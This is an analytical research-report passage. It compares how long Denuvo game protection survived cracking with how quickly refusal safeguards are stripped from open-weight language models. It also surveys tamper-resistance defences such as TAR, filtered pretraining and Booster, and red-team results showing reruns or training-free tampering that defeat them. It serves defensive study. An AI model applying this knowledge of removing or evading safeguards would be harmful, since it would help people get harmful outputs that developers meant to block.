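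Comparing cracked with uncracked games would mislead if crackers chose their targets by sales. Volckmann therefore tested whether a game's characteristics predicted cracking and found that they did not. Neither price nor review ratings predicted it, heise online's *Games* reported. "I exploit the randomness with which Denuvo is cracked," Volckmann wrote, as quoted by TweakTown. If chance determines which games are cracked early, those games should otherwise be similar to games cracked late, and a difference in their later sales can be attributed to the crack.

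With 86 games, though, the tests could have detected only a strong pattern. If half the games were expensive and half cheap, and about half of each group were cracked early, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 21 percentage points, so the tests could easily have missed a real difference of 10 or 15 points. Release date also mattered, and a game from early 2016 was far safer than one from late 2017. But the tests suggest that, within a given period, a game's own characteristics do little to predict when it will be cracked.

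The estimated loss depends strongly on the week of the crack. WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) gives these figures for the share of total revenue lost:

| Crack appears | Estimated loss of revenue |
|---|---|
| In the release week | About 20% |
| Six weeks after release | About 5% |
| Twelve weeks after release | Near zero |

Summaries of the average loss vary. Heise online gives a mean of 15% and a median of 20% for the first twelve weeks, while Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* gives an average of 19%. A simple curve through the first two weekly figures is

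loss in week w ≈ 20% × 2^(−(w − 1)/2.5)

so the loss halves every two and a half weeks. The curve gives about 1% for week 12, which agrees with the third figure. On this curve, delaying a crack from week 1 to week 3 saves about 8.5% of revenue, but delaying it from week 6 to week 8 saves only about 2%. The same fortnight is worth four times as much at launch.

Publishers rarely disclose sales, so Volckmann had to infer them. KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* describes the two stand-ins, the number of new Steam reviews and the average number of players, and notes that the study was limited to single-player games. In a game that people play online for years, the number of players says little about new sales. Reviews are the more direct measure, because people normally have to own a game on Steam to review it there. If a constant share k of buyers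 write one, then

new reviews = k × new sales

and a 20% fall in sales appears as a 20% fall in reviews, whatever k is. But k has to be the same before and after the crack. If buyers become 10% less likely to write a review at about the time of the crack, perhaps because the keenest fans bought the game first, the method would record a 10% loss of sales that never happened. The comparison with uncracked games of the same age removes this error only if their reviewers behave in the same way. Reviews also count copies and not money, so they miss discounts. Player counts have a different weakness, since they can fall because people finish a game or lose interest in it.

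Volckmann looked for a fall in signs of buying, rather than multiplying the number of pirated copies by the price. This method is less open than usual to the common objection that most pirates would never have paid and that free copies may advertise the game, because signs of buying would already include any advertising effect.

A stronger objection is that the 20% does not measure the profit from using Denuvo. The study compares protected games that were cracked with protected games that were not, so any sales lost because of Denuvo itself affect both groups and cancel out. Players complain of slower games, activation limits and the risk that a game will stop working when Denuvo's servers close, though the company denies that its software harms performance. *Studie*, a notice from the Rotterdam School of Management, points to research suggesting that games with Denuvo get worse ratings than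 others. Publishers also pay for the licence, reportedly through monthly charges or a fee for each activation.

Volckmann concluded that there is "little justification to employ Denuvo long-term", meaning for more than three months, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly*. Some publishers do remove Denuvo early, and Square Enix often does so about half a year after release. Ubisoft, however, has left it in some games that were already cracked. In a survival analysis, each early removal counts as a competing risk.

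The sample also ends three years before the reusable bypass. A bypass that many players are afraid to install may reduce sales less than a crack released on the same day, but no comparable estimate exists for 2026 games.

### What lengthened and shortened crack times

The factors below are in order of how much each seems to have changed the time to the first public crack or bypass. The ranking is a judgement, because no one has run a controlled comparison and several factors often changed together.

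1. Reusable methods shortened crack times the most. The bypass cut them from months or years to hours, for games of all ages and from many publishers. The evidence is strong, because the change came soon after the method's publication, while the games' own protection stayed largely the same.

2. The number of capable attackers probably comes next. Most games survived while only two people were known to be cracking Denuvo, and several groups were active when same-day cracks were common. The evidence is moderate, since harder versions may have driven crackers away and lengthened the work at the same time.

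3. New versions lengthened crack times in 2015 and again around 2018, and each time crackers caught up within about two years. The evidence that they buy time is fairly strong. How much they will buy is hard to predict, as the gain ranged from days for *Mega Man Star Force Legacy Collection* to more than a year for *Just Cause 3*.

4. Legal risk clearly stops some people. One cracker gave up after the 2018 police raid and a whole group after the 2026 lawsuit. The evidence that it lengthens crack times is weak, because others were fast again in 2019 and it is too early to judge the effect of the lawsuit.

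5. Cost or danger to the user affects how many people use a bypass more than when it appears. It did keep up the demand for full cracks after bypasses existed, so it may have shortened the wait for those. The evidence is anecdotal.

6. Demand for a game has the weakest support. Famous titles were among the first to fall to the bypass, but Volckmann's tests of price and ratings found no effect. Publishers mostly buy Denuvo for games that they expect to sell well, however, so nearly all 86 games had eager pirates waiting. A comparison of popular games with truly obscure ones might give a different answer.

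## How quickly safeguards have been removed from released models

Open-weight models have no record comparable to the one for Denuvo cracks. Papers and news reports seldom give the date on which someone first published an altered copy, and those that do usually cover famous models. Researchers know much more about how many altered copies exist and how often these comply with harmful requests. The evidence on speed consists of a handful of dated cases, which are easier to interpret alongside the larger counts.

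### Five dated cases

The earliest well-known case is Llama 2, which Meta released on 18 July 2023. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a talk for the Center for AI Safety, Mazeika (2024) said of the removal of its safeguards, "I think this was done within a week of Llama-2's release." This is a recollection from 15 months later, and it doesn't establish whether anyone published the result. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, counted altered models on Hugging Face by month and found that their growth began to accelerate after Llama 2's release. This is consistent with Mazeika's recollection, but monthly counts cannot confirm that the safeguards were removed within a week.

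The best-dated case is Qwen3.8-27B, an Alibaba model with about 28 billion parameters. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) confirms that the weights came out on Friday, 14 August 2026. EnGenious' *Qwen 3.8 Launched Friday. By Monday, It Had No Guardrails Left* (2026) puts the release at 15:00 UTC and reports that on Saturday someone uploaded a copy with the refusals removed. If Saturday is also in UTC, the refusals lasted between 9 and 33 hours. A version for personal computers followed on Sunday, and by Monday people had downloaded Saturday's copy 4,285 times.

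EnGenious sells audits of AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in showing that safeguards fail quickly. Its post dates the removal to two days after release in the introduction but one day after in the timeline. The evidence that the copy works comes from the uploader's own tests, in which the refusal rate on one standard set of harmful requests fell from 99% to zero and general ability changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points. If those figures are right, the copy would pass almost any test of removal, but the one-day lifetime is provisional until somebody else repeats the tests.

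Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, one of the strongest open-weight models of 2026, at some point in August. The Taiwanese news service 商傳媒 (Sun Media, 2026) reported on 3 September that a start-up had released an altered version on 31 August, so the safeguards lasted at most 30 days. The start-up says it removed the refusals and kept the model's skill at reasoning and programming, but its product still declines to write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. Whether this counts as removal depends on which requests the test contains. And if customers can reach the altered model only through the start-up's servers, nobody has published a copy in the sense used in this report.

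Sokhansanj's data give upper limits on how long safeguards lasted for two 2025 releases. By 9 September, when collection ended, Hugging Face had an altered version of a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had released alongside R1 on 20 January, and 429 altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, released on 28 April. Both lifetimes are left-censored, meaning that the safeguards were first removed at some unknown time before collection ended.

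| Model | Weights public | Removal reported | Lifetime | Source of the removal date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | Within a week | At most about 7 days | Researcher's recollection (Mazeika) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 20 January 2025 | By 9 September 2025 | At most 232 days | Journal article (Sokhansanj) |
| Qwen3 family | 28 April 2025 | By 9 September 2025 | At most 134 days | Journal article (Sokhansanj) |
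| Qwen3.8-27B | 14 August 2026 | 15 August 2026 | 1 day, provisional | Company blog (EnGenious) |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 0 to 30 days | News report (商傳媒) |

All five cases concern refusals. None of them dates the return of knowledge that a developer had filtered out or unlearned.

Because these lifetimes are so short, a small error in the starting date can greatly distort them. Alibaba announced Qwen3.8-27B on 3 August, 11 days before releasing its weights, so counting from the announcement would give a lifetime of 12 days instead of one. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of when developers should release weights, found a gap of the same length for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which customers could use on Moonshot's servers from 16 July 2026 and download from 27 July. For the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, the gap between announcement and weights was 264 days. The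 study recommends recording when each model was announced, when hosted access began, when the weights were published, and when a particular group could first run it.

No one appears to have published a distribution of the time from a model's release to the removal of its safeguards, and the five cases in the table are too few to provide one. A survival curve drawn from them would fall to zero within months because the table includes only models for which someone has reported an altered version.

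### Counting the altered models

10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, searched Hugging Face for altered models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. The company used 55 search terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and checked everything 15 prolific uploaders had published. This produced 17,727 candidates, which an AI model sorted, rejecting 30% as false matches. Of the remaining 12,360, 3,471 were models whose safeguards the uploader had deliberately removed, and 8,164 were repackaged copies of such models, mostly compressed to run on ordinary computers. The rest were sets of harmful training data and blends of several models.

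Each altered model has an average of 2.4 repackaged copies, usually under other people's accounts. If Hugging Face deletes the first upload, these copies remain, and some are on other sites. 10a Labs concludes that such takedowns do not meaningfully reduce availability. After 10a Labs collected its data, an account responsible for 936 repackaged copies disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that copies of the account's models are still in circulation.

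The number of repackaged copies per altered model varies widely. A single uploader's 192 altered models account for about 1,800 of the copies, or more than nine each. The other 3,279 have fewer than two each on average, and some probably have none. A takedown might therefore make an obscure altered model hard to find, but is unlikely to do so for a popular one. It does not restart the safeguard's lifetime in either case. 10a Labs did not measure how often a model stays available after a takedown.

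The ratio of 2.4 also helps narrow the vague upper limit for Qwen3. If it applied to those models too, about 126 of the 429 altered versions would be first-hand alterations, an average of nearly one a day since release. The first probably appeared within days rather than months, though this estimate uses a ratio from a different dataset and treats a whole family of models as one.

Far more people remove safeguards from models than crack Denuvo, which for years had only two known crackers. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had published altered models. Most of them (61%) had published only one, while 22 accounts were responsible for 31% of the total. One account altered models from 72 different families in 79 days. A new release therefore does not have to wait for one expert to be free, and the loss of any single uploader would hardly change how soon its safeguards are removed.

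The study has several weaknesses as a basis for forecasting. No human checked the AI model's sorting, so its error rate is unknown. The figures count uploads, and several uploads may contain the same weights. The search covered only Hugging Face, not Chinese hosting sites or private exchanges. It also relied largely on words that uploaders use to advertise the missing safeguards, so it would tend to miss models whose refusals a company had weakened by accident.

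### The effect of automation

In November 2025 a programmer released a free tool that automates the removal of refusals. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 newly altered models a month in the 22 months before the tool's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of accounts that had ever published one rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

The timing suggests that the tool caused much of the increase. Nobody published a model made with it in October, but in November it accounted for 132 models, more than half of the month's output. Sokhansanj also saw growth slowing by the end of August 2025, so the later surge is less likely to have been a continuation of an existing trend.

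The tool may not explain all of the increase. In early 2026 it accounted for 54% of newly altered models, or about 183 of the 338 a month. The remaining 155 or so are well above the earlier 89 a month. Some of these may also have been made with the tool, because 10a Labs found no sign of the method used for 21% of altered models and could not identify the tool used for another 17%. Developers were also releasing more models that people wanted to alter.

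Removing safeguards has become cheap. Sokhansanj cites a team that stripped most of the protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200 with 2024 technology. In Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story, the head of an AI security company said the job once required a senior employee of a leading laboratory but now needs only a laptop costing about $400. The process can take as little as a few minutes, though the largest models still need expensive hardware. For a small model, the hours of work E in the formula T = s + E/r + p are close to zero, so almost the entire lifetime consists of s, the wait until somebody starts, and p, the delay before they publish.

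A fourfold increase in altered models does not necessarily mean that safeguards fail four times as fast. If all the extra models were new versions of ones already stripped, safeguards would last just as long as before. If attempts on every model became 3.8 times as frequent, the effect would depend on how popular the model was. A model that used to be stripped after a day on average would be stripped after about six hours, which makes little practical difference. One that used to last 100 days would last 26. Automation could therefore remove the most days of protection from models whose safeguards used to last because few people cared about them. The account that worked through 72 model families suggests that some of the extra effort does reach such models.

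More altered models did not immediately lead to more use of them. 10a Labs also searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended altered models. It classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began around mid-2025, before the automated tool existed, and 10a Labs links it to easier installation. For people without technical skills, the important date may be when a version that runs easily on their own computer becomes available. For Qwen3.8-27B, that took two days instead of one.

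### How well the altered copies comply

A copy advertised as having no safeguards may still refuse many requests. Sokhansanj gave 20 altered models and five unaltered ones 50 unsafe requests each, on topics such as fraud, election disinformation and instructions for crimes. He chose models from different families, favoring large and recent ones. On average, the unaltered models complied with 19.2% of the requests and the altered ones with 80.0%.

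The preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* gave 18.8% and 74.1%, and 10a Labs quotes the preprint figure. The percentages above come from the journal article as first published, before Sokhansanj (2026) added a two-page note in January.

GPT-5 judged whether each reply complied. Sokhansanj chose it after comparing five AI models with his own reading of 300 replies. GPT-5 agreed with him 99.7% of the time, while the worst model agreed 68% of the time. The results are therefore close to what he would have decided himself, though no second person checked his reading. He also counted partial compliance as compliance, which raises the figures for both groups.

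The altered models' scores averaged 80%, with a standard deviation of 11.4 percentage points. If the scores followed a bell curve, about four of the 20 models would pass a test that required compliance with 90% of requests, and nearly all would pass at 50%. The first altered copy of a model would often fail the 90% test, so the lifetimes in the table could be too short by that standard. The Qwen3.8-27B copy would still pass if its uploader measured correctly.

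The starting point also varies. Before any alteration, the DeepSeek model in the table complied with 39% of requests, while the other four models averaged about 14%. A rise from 39% to 80% is a smaller loss of protection than a rise from 14% to 80%, although both altered copies would pass the same test.

Only about 3% of the altered models' replies were errors or nonsense, so removing the safeguards had not ruined the models. But this doesn't show that they were as capable as the originals, which the definition of a usable copy requires. The 50 requests also included several that matter mainly under Chinese or European rules, such as those on labelling deepfakes. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions rose from almost zero to more than 75%.

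### Which removals people report

Journalists have more reason to write about a safeguard that fails in a weekend than about one that fails after five months. Suppose 20 out of 100 releases lose their safeguards within a week, 40 lose them later and 40 keep them. If the press covers half of the quick removals and one in twenty of the slow ones, readers will learn of ten quick removals and two slow ones. They would conclude that 83% of removals happen within a week, when the true share is 33% of removals, or 20% of all releases.

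A second bias works in the opposite direction, because the first altered copy that a journalist or researcher notices may not be the first one published. Each reported date is therefore an upper limit on when the safeguards were first removed. The start-up's version of GLM-5.3 made the news because a company was selling it. A hobbyist could have uploaded another version weeks earlier without attracting attention.

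Altered models also come mostly from a few popular families. Llama models account for 4,386 of the 8,608 uploads in Sokhansanj's data, or 51%. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that runs well on home computers. These figures reflect which models people like to use and don't show how long safeguards last on less popular models. Dividing the number of altered models by the roughly two million models on Hugging Face gives about 0.4%, but this is not a removal rate because the total includes many repackaged and adapted versions of the same models and many models that never had safeguards.

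The share of altered models based on Microsoft's Phi family fell from 3.5% before March 2025 to 1.4% afterwards, even though Microsoft kept releasing new versions. Sokhansanj suggests that Phi's safeguards are harder to remove, perhaps because of the way Microsoft trains the models to reason. The share may equally have fallen because people lost interest in Phi. Counting failed attempts would show which explanation is right, but people seldom publish those. Abliteration is a common way to remove safeguards. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) compared older and newer models from the same families and found that refusals had not become uniformly harder to remove.

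A fairer record would start with a list of releases compiled without knowing which had been altered. For each release, a researcher would record the date the weights came out and the date of the earliest altered copy, and would mark releases with no known altered copy as censored, meaning that no removal had yet been observed. 10a Labs already has much of this data, because it recorded when each altered model appeared on Hugging Face and could trace the origin of the underlying model in about 94% of cases. Starting afresh would be harder, because when a site deletes an altered model, the upload date may be lost too. The earliest copy still online can then make the safeguards appear to have lasted longer than they did.

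## How tamper-resistant training works and how long it holds in tests

Ordinary refusal training fails within dozens of fine-tuning steps, so even hobbyists can remove it. Some researchers have tried to make a model's safeguards harder to remove before its release. They may simulate an attack during training and adjust the weights until the safeguard survives it. Or they may leave hazardous text out of the training data, so that an attacker has to teach the model the subject instead of uncovering what it already learned. Researchers measure how long these safeguards last by the attacker's effort, usually in training steps, and some tests end while the safeguard is still intact.

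### Training against simulated attacks

The best-known method that imitates an attacker is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Rishub Tamirisa, Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024. Their main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. They aimed to make the model fail expert questions related to biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, even after hostile fine-tuning.

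TAR begins with a model that already has a safeguard. For hazardous knowledge, the team first trained the model to turn its internal signals into noise whenever it read text on the subject. This brought its accuracy on the biology questions down to 27%, close to guessing, but test attacks raised it again to 62% on average. The rest of the method is there to prevent that recovery. It repeats the following cycle, 750 times in the main experiments:

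1. A program copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker might. This is the inner loop.
2. It measures how well the safeguard works in the tampered copy.
3. It calculates how to change the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage to the safeguard.
4. It calculates how to change them so that the model keeps its ordinary abilities.
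5. It applies a weighted sum of the two changes to the original weights, discards the copy and starts again with another simulated attack.

Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the tampered copy would mean tracing its influence through all 64 steps, which takes too much computation with 8 billion weights. TAR instead treats the attack as if it had added a fixed amount to each weight, so any change that would improve the safeguard in the copy can be applied directly to the original. The team also measured the copy at several points during the simulated attack, so that one attack could stand in for several of different lengths. In tests, training against longer simulated attacks made the protection last longer, which suggests that developers can add some resistance by using more computing power.

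### The objective

In mathematical terms, TAR looks for the weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

λ_TR × average of L_TR(attack(θ), D_TR) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ, D_retain)

attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and the average runs over the attacks used in training. D_TR is a set of hazardous texts, separate from those that the simulated attacker trains on. L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, which is low if the safeguard still works in the tampered copy. D_retain is a set of harmless texts, and L_retain is low if the model still handles them well. The two λs weight the goals, and the team set them to 4 for tamper resistance and 1 for ordinary ability.

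The second loss has two parts:

L_retain(θ, D_retain) = average of [ L_LM(θ, x) + ‖z_θ(x) − z_θ₀(x)‖² ]

L_LM is the usual error in predicting the next word of a harmless text x. The term z_θ(x) stands for the model's internal signals as it processes x, and θ₀ is the model with its initial safeguard, before the simulated attacks began. The squared distance between z_θ(x) and z_θ₀(x) penalises any change in how the model processes harmless text.

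A developer also has to decide what L_TR should reward. An earlier method made the attacker's prediction error as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack and then fell back, so the attacker soon recovered. TAR instead maximises entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens. Entropy is highest when all V tokens are equally likely and the model is guessing at random. This maximum is ln V, or about 11.76 for the 128,256 tokens of Llama 3. By the end of training, the model stayed near this maximum at every step of the simulated attacks.

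The attack appears only in the first term of the objective, and no term rewards a tampered copy for remaining useful. Where the safeguard held, the copy usually lost much of its general ability too. This loss matters little to the developer, but it could hurt an honest user whose training data include some of the hazardous biology. Harmless data caused no such problem. When the team fine-tuned a TAR model on economics texts, its accuracy in economics rose from 60% to 65%, while its accuracy on the hazardous biology questions rose only from 28% to 30%.

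### What TAR achieved and what it cost

The table gives the results from the paper's 2025 conference version. Every test question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%. The general-knowledge test leaves out subjects close to the hazardous one.

| Hazardous subject | Accuracy without a safeguard | With TAR, before attacks | With TAR, average after attacks | General knowledge without and with TAR |
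|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% and 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% and 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% and 60.7% |

In biology, the attacks recovered about 22% of the unprotected model's above-chance accuracy. Against the best alternative in the comparison, an older unlearning method, they recovered about 80%.

The biology version of TAR scored 12.6 points lower on general knowledge than the original model, losing about 30% of its accuracy above guessing. With a milder setting that developers can choose (λ_TR at 1 instead of 4), general knowledge was 62.5% and accuracy on the biology questions after attacks was 39.9%. The stronger setting protected better, lowering accuracy after attacks by a further 4.7 points, but it also lowered general knowledge by a further 7.8 points. Few companies would accept that tradeoff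 in a model meant to compete with others.

TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After five test attacks, an average of 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training. Before any tampering, attempts succeeded more often against the TAR model (31.4%) than against the model with ordinary training (14.7%). The TAR model's conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

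The method also protects best against attacks like those used in its training. Adding one new kind of simulated attack to the training cut accuracy after real attacks of that kind from 58.7% to 29.7%. So developers can fix a weakness they know about, but only before release.

### Why "thousands" of steps became "hundreds"

The abstract of the first version of the TAR paper says that attackers cannot remove TAR safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", but the conference version says hundreds of steps.

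The first version reported 28 test attacks on the biology safeguard. Most ran for 1,000 steps and two ran for 5,000, and they varied in data, learning rate and other settings. After nearly all of them, the model's accuracy was still close to random guessing, but two attacks that used a lighter form of fine-tuning broke the safeguard. The chemistry safeguard withstood 23 of 24 attacks and the cybersecurity safeguard 21 of 24.

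An appendix to the revised paper attributes the problem to a fault in the fine-tuning software. Such software normally shuffles the training texts, and their order can affect the outcome. The fault had overridden the team's random settings, so the test attacks on TAR used only orders that the simulated attacks had already used during training. Once the team fixed the fault, the outcome at 1,000 steps varied with the order, but in nearly all the attacks the safeguard held for 500 steps whatever the order. The conference version therefore assumes an attacker who fine-tunes for about 500 steps, and reports results for 26 attacks, averaged over several repeats.

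Tamirisa and colleagues also found that their set of harmless texts contained a good deal of the hazardous material, so training had reinforced knowledge in the first models that it was meant to remove. They cleaned the data and trained new models.

Even the corrected averages can mislead, because an attacker needs only one success and an average can hide it. An average accuracy of 35.2% after 26 attacks could mean that each attack recovered a little biology knowledge, or that 21 attacks recovered none, leaving accuracy at 28.1%, and five raised it to 65%.

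### Outside tests of TAR

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) had found this variation before the correction, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They reran three of the original tests on TAR's biology safeguard five times each, changing only the random order. TAR's developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45%. In the reruns, the best of the five attempts exceeded 60% in all three tests, close to the unprotected model's accuracy. The developers' results fell within the range of the reruns, so they were real but favorable to TAR by chance.

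A second defence, Representation Noising, failed in the same way. Its developers had reported that a model with the defence still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. At two of the training settings that Qi and colleagues reran, the worst of five runs produced a model about as harmful as one without the defence. Small changes to the settings or software made attacks on both defences succeed more reliably.

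Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a master's-level study at MIT, also found that the same attack on TAR can succeed from one random starting point and fail from another. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose that q is 20%. A developer who runs the test once has an 80% chance of seeing the safeguard hold, and one who runs it five times still has a 33% chance of never seeing it fail. The developer needs 14 runs to have a 95% chance of finding the weakness. An attacker needs five runs on average, and can do them at the same time on rented computers. Randomness of this kind gives some protection because it makes removal several times as expensive, but a single successful defence is weak evidence that the next attempt will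 fail.

Qi and colleagues also found side effects that the original tests had missed. The TAR model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 74% to 5%, and its score on a programming test from 55% to 21%, often because it produced nonsense. It gave garbled answers even to questions such as "What is microbiology?". It also complied more often with other harmful requests. On one set, its rate of harmful answers rose from 4% to 19%, perhaps because the new training had partly overwritten its earlier refusal training.

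An earlier release of the model scored around 25% on the standard biology test, suggesting that it had lost the knowledge, but it scored above 45% when testers presented the same questions differently. The later release no longer had this weakness, but it produced garbled output on harmless biology far more often. The standard test alone would not have revealed either problem.

Qi and colleagues compare such defences to safes, and do not conclude that the defences are useless. Testing laboratories rate safes against a stated kind of attack. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Buyers know that the rating does not cover longer attacks or other tools. A claim that a safeguard "resists fine-tuning" states no such limits, so it is much easier to misread.

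### TamperBench: 21 models and nine kinds of tampering

Until recently each team tested its own defence in its own way, which made the defences hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models against the same nine kinds of tampering. Some imitated an honest user who fine-tunes on harmless data, and others were hostile. The team tried 40 settings for each combination of model and method, 7,560 attempts in all, and kept the most harmful result from each combination.

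The score runs from 0 to 1 and rises when answers to harmful requests are compliant, specific and convincing. An attempt counted only if the tampered model kept at least 90% of its original score on a general-knowledge test, a condition that resembles the definition of a usable copy. Without it, one Qwen model with 8 billion parameters scored high on harmfulness while its general-knowledge score fell from 59% to 18%, so its harmful answers would probably have been of little use.

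All 21 models, including the five with special defences, failed, each with a worst result above 0.74. TAR gave the clearest improvement among the five, reducing the worst result from 0.88 to about 0.76. But the TAR model scored only about 18% for general knowledge before anyone tampered with it, compared with about 45% without TAR. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, though part came from answers in the wrong format. Another defence, CRL, kept the model's abilities and made it somewhat safer after harmless fine-tuning, but it made no real difference against hostile tampering.

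Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves, each to three models. Four of the defences changed the average result of hostile tampering by at most 0.04 on two of the models. Two others reduced the Llama models' general-knowledge scores to between 7% and 9%, but those models could still produce harmful answers.

The defences did better when the team weakened the attack to at most 64 steps, with harmful examples making up only 2% of the data. After some tuning, a defence called Booster reduced one model's score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. On another model it reduced the score only from 0.56 to 0.41, and against the full attack neither Booster nor a variant of TAR kept any model below 0.82. Such training may therefore be mainly useful for preventing accidents. When a company fine-tunes a model on customer emails, a few of them abusive, the process is much more like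 the weak attack than the full one.

In a smaller set of tests, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached 0.93 after one kind of hostile tampering, compared with 0.83 for a related model with 8 billion. The larger model costs more to retrain, but these tests provide no evidence that its refusals are harder to remove.

### Leaving the knowledge out

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text, with and without filtering.

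The team listed specialist terms from more than 24,000 biology documents. A program flagged every training document with at least two of them, about 8% of the main training data. The strictest version of the filter removed every flagged document. A less strict version used a small AI model to check the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restore the harmless ones, which reduced the share removed at that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%. Neither version noticeably reduced the models' other abilities.

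Each of the 10,000-step fine-tuning attacks took around 17 hours on two high-end processors. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with defences added after training. Harmless fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text soon undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal signals on hazardous subjects, but it had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of those subjects.

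This result warrants caution. The models were small, and the team trained them only until the unfiltered one answered half of a public set of biology questions correctly. That set is a poor test, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The team removed questions whose answers other models could guess, and tested the models without showing them the possible answers. On that harder test, the filtered models scored no better than chance. On multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model but kept some ability. One form of tampering that did not change the weights was surprisingly effective. A much larger model might also work out missing facts from the harmless biology it learned.

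To measure how well a filtered model can use hazardous text supplied to it, the team prepared 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did well when given the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, so the two defences complement each other, but no combination withstood testers who both retrained the model and supplied the text. The importance of this weakness is debatable. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper may not need the model to read it. However, a novice may need help to understand it.

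They also tried teaching the models false biology. They had another AI model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors and mixed the results into the training data. This gave no convincing extra protection and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The false documents may have made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

### Safety pretraining, self-destructing models and tampering without training

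Safety pretraining applies a similar idea to behaviour. The developer shapes the model's initial training, for instance by filtering out harmful and toxic text, so that safe behaviour does not depend entirely on later fine-tuning. The published tests that *Deep Ignorance* reviews used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

A self-destructing model is supposed to become useless when somebody retrains it for a harmful purpose, so the safeguard does not have to prevent the retraining itself. An early version from 2023 made a small language model hard to retrain for one narrow classification task. TAR grew out of that work and partly has the same effect, since attacks that fail to recover the hazardous knowledge also tend to damage the model. Self-Degraded Defense, one of the seven defences that Hossain and colleagues applied, is also designed to make the model self-destruct, but it made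 almost no difference to hostile tampering on the two models mentioned above.

Both ideas assume that an attacker will retrain the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tested a model with safety pretraining, one with a self-destructive safeguard, and the larger Qwen3.5-9B against two kinds of tampering that need no training. Harmful answers increased substantially, so a safeguard designed to survive thousands of training steps can fail without any retraining.

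An attacker can choose the cheapest method, so the effort that matters is

E = min(E₁, E₂, E₃, …)

where each term is the cost of one way to defeat the safeguard. Suppose that retraining costs $50 and another method $5. A defence that raises the cost of retraining to $5,000 leaves the attacker's bill at $5. Tests of retraining alone would record a hundredfold improvement.

Some tampering leaves the weights unchanged, so it resembles a bypass and does not end the safeguard's lifetime. A forecast of harm still has to include it.

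### Test results as lifetimes

If a safeguard is still intact when a test ends after 1,000 steps, its lifetime is censored, meaning we know only that it is longer than 1,000 steps.

| Safeguard | Tester | Test | Lifetime in attacker effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older unlearning method, biology | Tamirisa and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Under 20 steps |
| TAR, biology | Tamirisa and colleagues | 500 steps, several random orders | More than 500 steps in most tests, censored |
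| TAR, biology | Qi and colleagues | 1,000 steps, best of five attempts | At most 1,000 steps per attempt |
| Booster, refusals, on its best model | Hossain and colleagues | Up to 64 steps with little harmful data | Longer than the weak test, censored |
| Filtering, biology | *Deep Ignorance* | About 10,000 steps | More than 10,000 steps, censored |
| Safety-pretrained and self-destructing models | *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* | Tampering without training | No training steps needed |

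The two tests together suggest that TAR lasts between 500 and 1,000 steps (an interval-censored lifetime) against an attacker who uses similar settings and can make several attempts. Five attempts of 1,000 steps use 5,000 steps of computing, though the successful one uses only 1,000. Reports of attacker effort should give both numbers, because the total determines the cost and the length of one attempt determines the shortest possible delay.

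Combining all these rows into one survival curve would be a mistake, because they differ in step size, tester skill and definition of failure. Censoring can also bias the results. Stopping after a budget of 1,000 steps set in advance produces an ordinary censored case, but stopping as soon as the safeguard starts to weaken makes it look more durable than it is. The 500-step limit for TAR has some of this problem, since the team chose it after seeing the results at 1,000 steps. The team was right to reduce its claim, but confirming the lower one would take a new test.

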